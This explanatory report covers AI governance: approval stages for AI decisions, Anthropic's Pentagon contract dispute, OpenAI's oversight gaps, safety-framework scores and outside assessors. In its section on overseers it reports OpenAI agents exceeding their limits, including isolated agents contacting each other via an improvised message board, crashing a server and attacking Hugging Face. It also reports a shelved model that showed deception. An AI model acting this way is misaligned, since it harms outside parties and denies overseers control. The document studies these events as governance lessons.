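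The number of patients is easy to check but is limited evidence of safety. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If the first 500 contain none, the rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500 (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

A larger weekly sample also makes it more likely that errors are caught early. Suppose an update causes the AI to choose the wrong treatment for 2% of patients. A physician who checks 50 cases a week has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week, but one who checks 10 has only an 18% chance. After each update, the company could temporarily return to reviewing every case.

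A company can use the same approach for other decisions, with performance conditions as well as a count. A lender that wants AI to decide on small loans might use these stages:

| Stage | What the AI may do | Human check | Who approves the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 applications | Recommend a decision | A loan officer decides every case | Heads of credit and model risk, jointly |
| Next 2,000 | Approve loans up to £5,000 | An officer reviews approvals within two days and decides all other cases | Chief risk officer |
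| Afterwards | The same | Officers check 100 approvals a week and decide all other cases | Board risk committee, for any higher limit |

In this example, the AI never refuses an applicant on its own, because a later apology may not help much if the applicant has lost a home or a business opportunity. Returning the system to an earlier stage should be easier than advancing it. Any of the approvers could send it back, and it should go back automatically if the error rate passes a preset limit. Otherwise, a team that has already cut its loan officers may argue that the old checks are no longer practical.

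### Anthropic, the Pentagon and contract terms

A contract can commit a company to uses of its model that the board never considered. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, began over a few words about permitted use.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two bans.

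Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and Amodei refused on 26 February.

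The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers that might expose the government to threats such as sabotage or spying. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department ordered staff on 6 March to remove Claude within 180 days.

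The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government, finding "ample support" for the government's conclusion that Claude was a security risk.

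The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. Lin's decision set aside one designation and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Under the Washington ruling, the department can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

The government's best argument is that armed forces cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that may object to a lawful operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two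 of the three judges at the May appeal hearing also suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier could justify the supply-risk label.

Anthropic replies that the department could have chosen another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The limits existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department had installed it, and could not enforce the limits technically or see directly how the military used the model. In its petition, Anthropic says the appeals ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

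On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Whoever wins the case, the contract's value was a poor guide to what was at stake. The agreement was worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Accepting the terms was also risky, because the military might have used Claude for something Anthropic believed the model could not do safely.

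A company that sells to governments could divide approval of such terms like this:

| Contract term | Who could approve it |
|---|---|
| Removing an ordinary limit on use | General counsel and head of safety, jointly |
| Removing a limit that the company has publicly promised to keep | Full board |
| Allowing any lawful use in a field where errors could kill people | Full board, after hearing from the head of safety |
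| Letting the customer keep a copy of the weights | The same body that approves a weight release |
| Ending supply and helping the customer switch | Chief executive, under terms agreed at the start |

The board should settle the second and third rows before negotiations begin, because there may be little time afterward. Anthropic had only three days between Hegseth's ultimatum and the deadline. Directors can tell negotiators which limits they may trade away and decide how much business the company is willing to lose to keep the others. They should also agree how long the company will keep supplying a customer if talks break down. The Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while barring its contractors from using it.

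## Where approval rules fail and what outside reviews have found

A company can assign approval rights sensibly and still make its decisions some other way. Most documented cases come from OpenAI, because a trial, two attorneys general and several former employees have revealed more about its internal workings than outsiders know about its rivals. These cases do not show that OpenAI breaks its rules more often than other developers.

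### Approvals that people skipped or misreported

In 2022, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models before release. That year, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan noted that Microsoft first denied the test, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

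Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman did not mention it. It is unclear whether he knew about it by then. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says he failed to tell the directors. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leaders at the time.

Hagey also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

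Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar episode under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that she said Altman had told her the company's lawyers did not think a new model needed to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had told her the truth, she said no. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

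Murati's testimony is the best evidence of the three because she took part in the events and spoke under oath. It is still one person's account, and Toner had voted to remove Altman in 2023. OpenAI said in 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's brief removal and traced it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided. A company can avoid this by having the reviewing body send its decisions straight to the directors. It should also require separate approval for any exemption from review. If only the general counsel could grant exemptions, in writing, an executive could not create one just by saying it existed.

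The India test exposed a different gap. Microsoft could run GPT-4 itself, so OpenAI could advise it but not stop it. A developer that gives a partner a working copy of an unreleased model should make any unapproved public test a breach of contract and require the partner to report every test directly to the safety board.

### Overseers without staff or information

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it first has to hear about the problem and understand it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported no sign of dedicated oversight staff at the OpenAI Foundation. It also reported that the foundation had hired nobody full-time until March and still had no chief executive. The hires the foundation had announced mostly worked on grants and general operations.

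The same report reconstructs the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It does not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Each was a point at which a matrix could have required escalation:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Possible escalation rule |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have worked separately used an improvised message board | Any unexpected contact between isolated agents goes to the head of security |
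| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that stopping it "was not required" | Someone outside the team must approve a decision to continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed testing | The head of security approves the restart and informs the committee |

OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and realised this only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Even a well-staffed committee would have struggled to act on information that the company had missed.

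Not For Private Gain also checked whether OpenAI had kept 20 commitments to the attorneys general. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight because it found no evidence to the contrary. It found three possible breaches, including one of the duty to give the foundation enough staff and resources. The other four commitments were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Staff at advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring wrote the review, but these results are more cautious than their general criticism.

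OpenAI says the foundation's committee does oversee safety and would supervise the company's investigation of the break-in. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models, in addition to the delays caused by its requests for data, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has some real authority, although the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

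Bret Taylor, who chairs both the company's board and the foundation's, gave a different impression at the same trial. When a lawyer asked whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research, he said that the company "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". It is reasonable for the foundation to leave research to the company, but part-time directors still need people who can read a test report, find what it leaves out and ask the company for it.

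OpenAI also disputes the Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson said the people leading work on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). On either account, Jain is now the person best placed to see how the risks relate to each other. The committee would depend less on her if each of those leaders could also report to it directly.

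### When objecting may cost people their jobs

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

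The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts may be partly true. A company building dangerous models has good reason to protect information about them, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a fair concern. Outsiders can't judge the case without seeing the rule and the messages.

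The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking openly, whichever account is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that how people had communicated about the dismissals had made others less willing to disagree openly on safety. Reviewers who do not know which conversations could end their careers will probably have fewer of them, and whoever approves the next model will then have worse evidence.

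Stelling and colleagues had already given OpenAI's 2025 framework 25% for protecting people who speak up, because it mentions a whistleblowing policy but does not promise to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic's scored 90%. It let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the directors. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

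A matrix could require the board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who holds a veto or has formally objected to a launch in the past year. The committee could still approve a dismissal that the evidence supported. The company should also give staff a written list of what they may share with each outside evaluator.

### A model that OpenAI held back

Eleven days before OpenAI announced the dismissals, news emerged that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

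This is the clearest public example of OpenAI's own tests stopping a launch. The company had a standard that a model could fail, ran the tests before release and acted on the result despite commercial pressure. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may have delayed the company by only a few weeks.

It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a delegate would have been responsible for it. If OpenAI's executives agreed to hold the model back, the case shows that they will sometimes act on bad test results, but not whether the foundation's committee could stop a model they were determined to release.

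### How 12 safety frameworks divide decisions

Individual cases cannot show how common these weaknesses are. Stelling and colleagues compared companies more broadly, but only on what they wrote in their published frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and marked down loose wording such as "we may consider".

Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total score, and decision-making a quarter of that. Four criteria count equally towards decision-making:

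| Company | Named owner for each risk | Risk committee of managers | Rules for deciding whether to proceed | Escalation after incidents | Decision-making overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 0% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 54% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 44% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 44% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| Amazon | 25% | 10% | 75% | 25% | 34% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 75% | 10% | 30% |
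| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 28% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 13% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 13% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came first at 54% but scored zero for named risk owners. Its framework sets up a governance board of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, but does not say which of them is responsible for which risk. If a biological risk goes unnoticed, each could reasonably say that another should have caught it.

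Another reason to treat G42's result with some caution is that the study came from SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

Of the 12 companies, 10 scored at least 50% on rules for deciding whether to proceed, the category where most companies did best. Nine scored zero for a management risk committee. A company that copied the best provision in each category would score 79%, far above any actual framework. These provisions are ordinary management arrangements, so companies could adopt most of them without waiting for new research.

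Some low scores depend on how the study sorts its criteria. OpenAI scores zero for a management risk committee but 90% under a separate heading for advisory committees, because of its Safety Advisory Group. The scores are also dated because they cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

Google DeepMind's rules became vaguer during the study. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, that could review decisions. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The company may still use the same councils, but outsiders can no longer check whether a decision went to the right one.

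### What grades can and cannot show

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, but Not For Private Gain could find no dedicated staff for that committee. Both findings can be accurate, since Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A company with sound internal rules could also score badly because it keeps them private.

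A published promise makes some failures easier to see. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Without that promise, the missing card would still have been a gap in xAI's practice, but it would not have broken a commitment.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assesses more than companies' frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the institute's summer 2026 index. The reviewers relied mostly on public material and a survey, which all the companies except Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral answered.

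No company scored above a C+ overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic ranked first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. In the index's governance and accountability category, which had four indicators, one company received a B, the highest grade, and four received Fs.

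The index uses more kinds of evidence than the framework study, but it also favors companies that publish a lot and answer surveys. An F for a company that stayed silent may reflect poor practice, secrecy or both. Customers and regulators can't learn from either set of grades what happened the last time a reviewer objected to a launch.

### What surveys of directors add

Surveys of ordinary companies suggest that boards now discuss AI much more than they control it. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook* collects results from two 2025 surveys, one by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and one by the consultancy Deloitte.

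| Finding | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Full board sets aside time to discuss AI | 62%, up from 28% in 2023 | NACD |
| Board has had an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% | NACD |
| Board has an established AI education plan for directors | 18% | NACD |
| AI is on the agenda at every board meeting | 17% | Deloitte |
| Board has little or no knowledge or experience of AI | 66% | Deloitte |

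EqualAI also reports that 36% of boards have adopted a formal AI governance framework and that only 6% have set metrics for managers to report on. It gives no sample sizes. Deloitte surveyed about 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, so some of the answers are managers' opinions of their boards.

The low figure for audits is the most worrying for anyone writing a matrix, because a board that does not know where the company uses AI cannot tell whether the right decisions are reaching it. Some of the 36% with a framework may have one that only sets out principles. A better survey would ask whether the board had approved, changed or stopped a particular AI project in the past year.

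### A named owner, a date, a number and a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to tell a working control from a description of one. When a company says that somebody can stop a dangerous AI system, its answer should contain four things:

- the name of the person who owns the decision, not just a committee or job title;
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
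- a stop that people have used, or tested while an independent observer watched.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather a company admit that it has never used or tested its stop mechanism than describe a process. They warn against using the number of stops as a score, because many stops can mean either careful supervision or careless earlier work. They think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative.

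OpenAI's public record meets this standard only in part. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has used its power to formally delay releases twice, but it does not include dates or the names of those who decided. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the record includes a stop and an approximate date, but who made the decision is again unclear.

The evidence for such an answer would come from decision records, which people should write before they act. Rosenbacke and colleagues divide a record into five parts. An insurer that wanted AI to assess claims might fill them in like this:

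| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the evidence | Testing team, using 2,000 past claims |
| Who challenged the decision, and why | Head of claims, because the test included no handwritten files |
| Who decided | Chief operating officer, on 10 March; approved typed claims only |
| Whether anyone can still stop or undo it | Any senior engineer can suspend the system; a drill on 14 February took nine minutes |
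| What happened afterwards | Added in June: staff corrected 31 payments |

This record would count as a decision that changed after a challenge. Anyone who later proposed using the system on handwritten claims would also find the objection and know what to test.

The full record would go to an independent supervisor. A public summary would include the decision owner's name and whether anyone had objected, but not the objectors' names. A junior employee could then object without becoming publicly known for it.

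Testing a stop should include checking both that the off switch works and that people use it promptly, because they may be slow to do so, as OpenAI's staff were in September. A useful drill would start with a realistic alarm, sent without warning to whoever is on duty, and measure how long they take to understand it, decide and act. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills in its framework, which is one reason the framework has the highest score for escalation.

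Companies that use AI but don't build it need the same discipline for agents that run on a schedule. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, an expiry date and no more access than it needs. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but they call the figure rough because a vendor of control tools paid for the survey.

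### Whether naming one person makes things worse

One objection to naming a decision owner is that the company will blame that person for whatever goes wrong. A failed launch usually has many causes, such as a weak test, a rushed schedule and a budget cut two years earlier, and the person who signed last may have had little control over any of them. People who expect blame may also refuse anything risky, including products that would do a lot of good.

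Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that naming a person is meant to keep responsibility for decisions from getting lost in a committee, not to make one person answer for the whole institution. When something goes wrong, reviewers should judge how the person made the decision, not how it turned out. They would ask whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided retaliating against critics. Someone who did all this could cite the record in their defence.

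They compare the alternative to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They also admit that judging the process only reduces this problem, and that a complex failure will not always trace back to one person or decision.

The reply is convincing if the reviewers are independent. If the chief executive picks them, the company can still use the record to blame a subordinate. The argument is weaker on excessive caution, since a review that starts only after something goes wrong will never examine a good product that somebody refused to approve. A company could correct for this by recording refusals the same way it records approvals and having the board review a sample of both each year.

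### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
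|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can see | What they need within an agreed scope |
| What they may publish | Their own reports; Anthropic cannot veto them but may require narrow redactions | Their own reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Can they block a launch? | No | No |

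METR's access at Anthropic appears broader, which matters because a company that sets the scope of a review can leave out the area where it has a problem. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. But OpenAI uses four organisations, so one may notice something that another misses.

The right to publish is an improvement. When Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks, none included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The value of this right depends on how the companies use their remaining powers to redact and delay reports. Redacting a password does no harm, but redacting a failed test result could mislead readers. A two-month delay could mean that a report appears after the launch it was about.

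Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who wrote about the plan that October, think the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and supervisors can escalate from questions to warnings to orders and eventually freeze a product. They consider someone who has access and may publish but cannot act to be an auditor rather than a supervisor.

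One proposal is for developers to pay into a common fund that would employ the supervisors. By contract, a supervisor could stop a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside an isolated environment. An emergency stop would be brief unless an independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly. Because the first developer to accept such terms might fall behind its rivals, the stops would take effect only once enough developers had signed.

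It is reasonable to hesitate before giving outsiders a veto. They may not understand the product as well as the staff do, and they do not bear the consequences of a mistaken veto. They may also be reluctant to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

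A developer could give its assessors a smaller power now, the power to delay a launch. If an assessor objected in writing, the launch would wait five working days while the objection went directly to the board's safety committee. The committee could still allow the launch, but it would have to record its reasons and let the assessor publish them.
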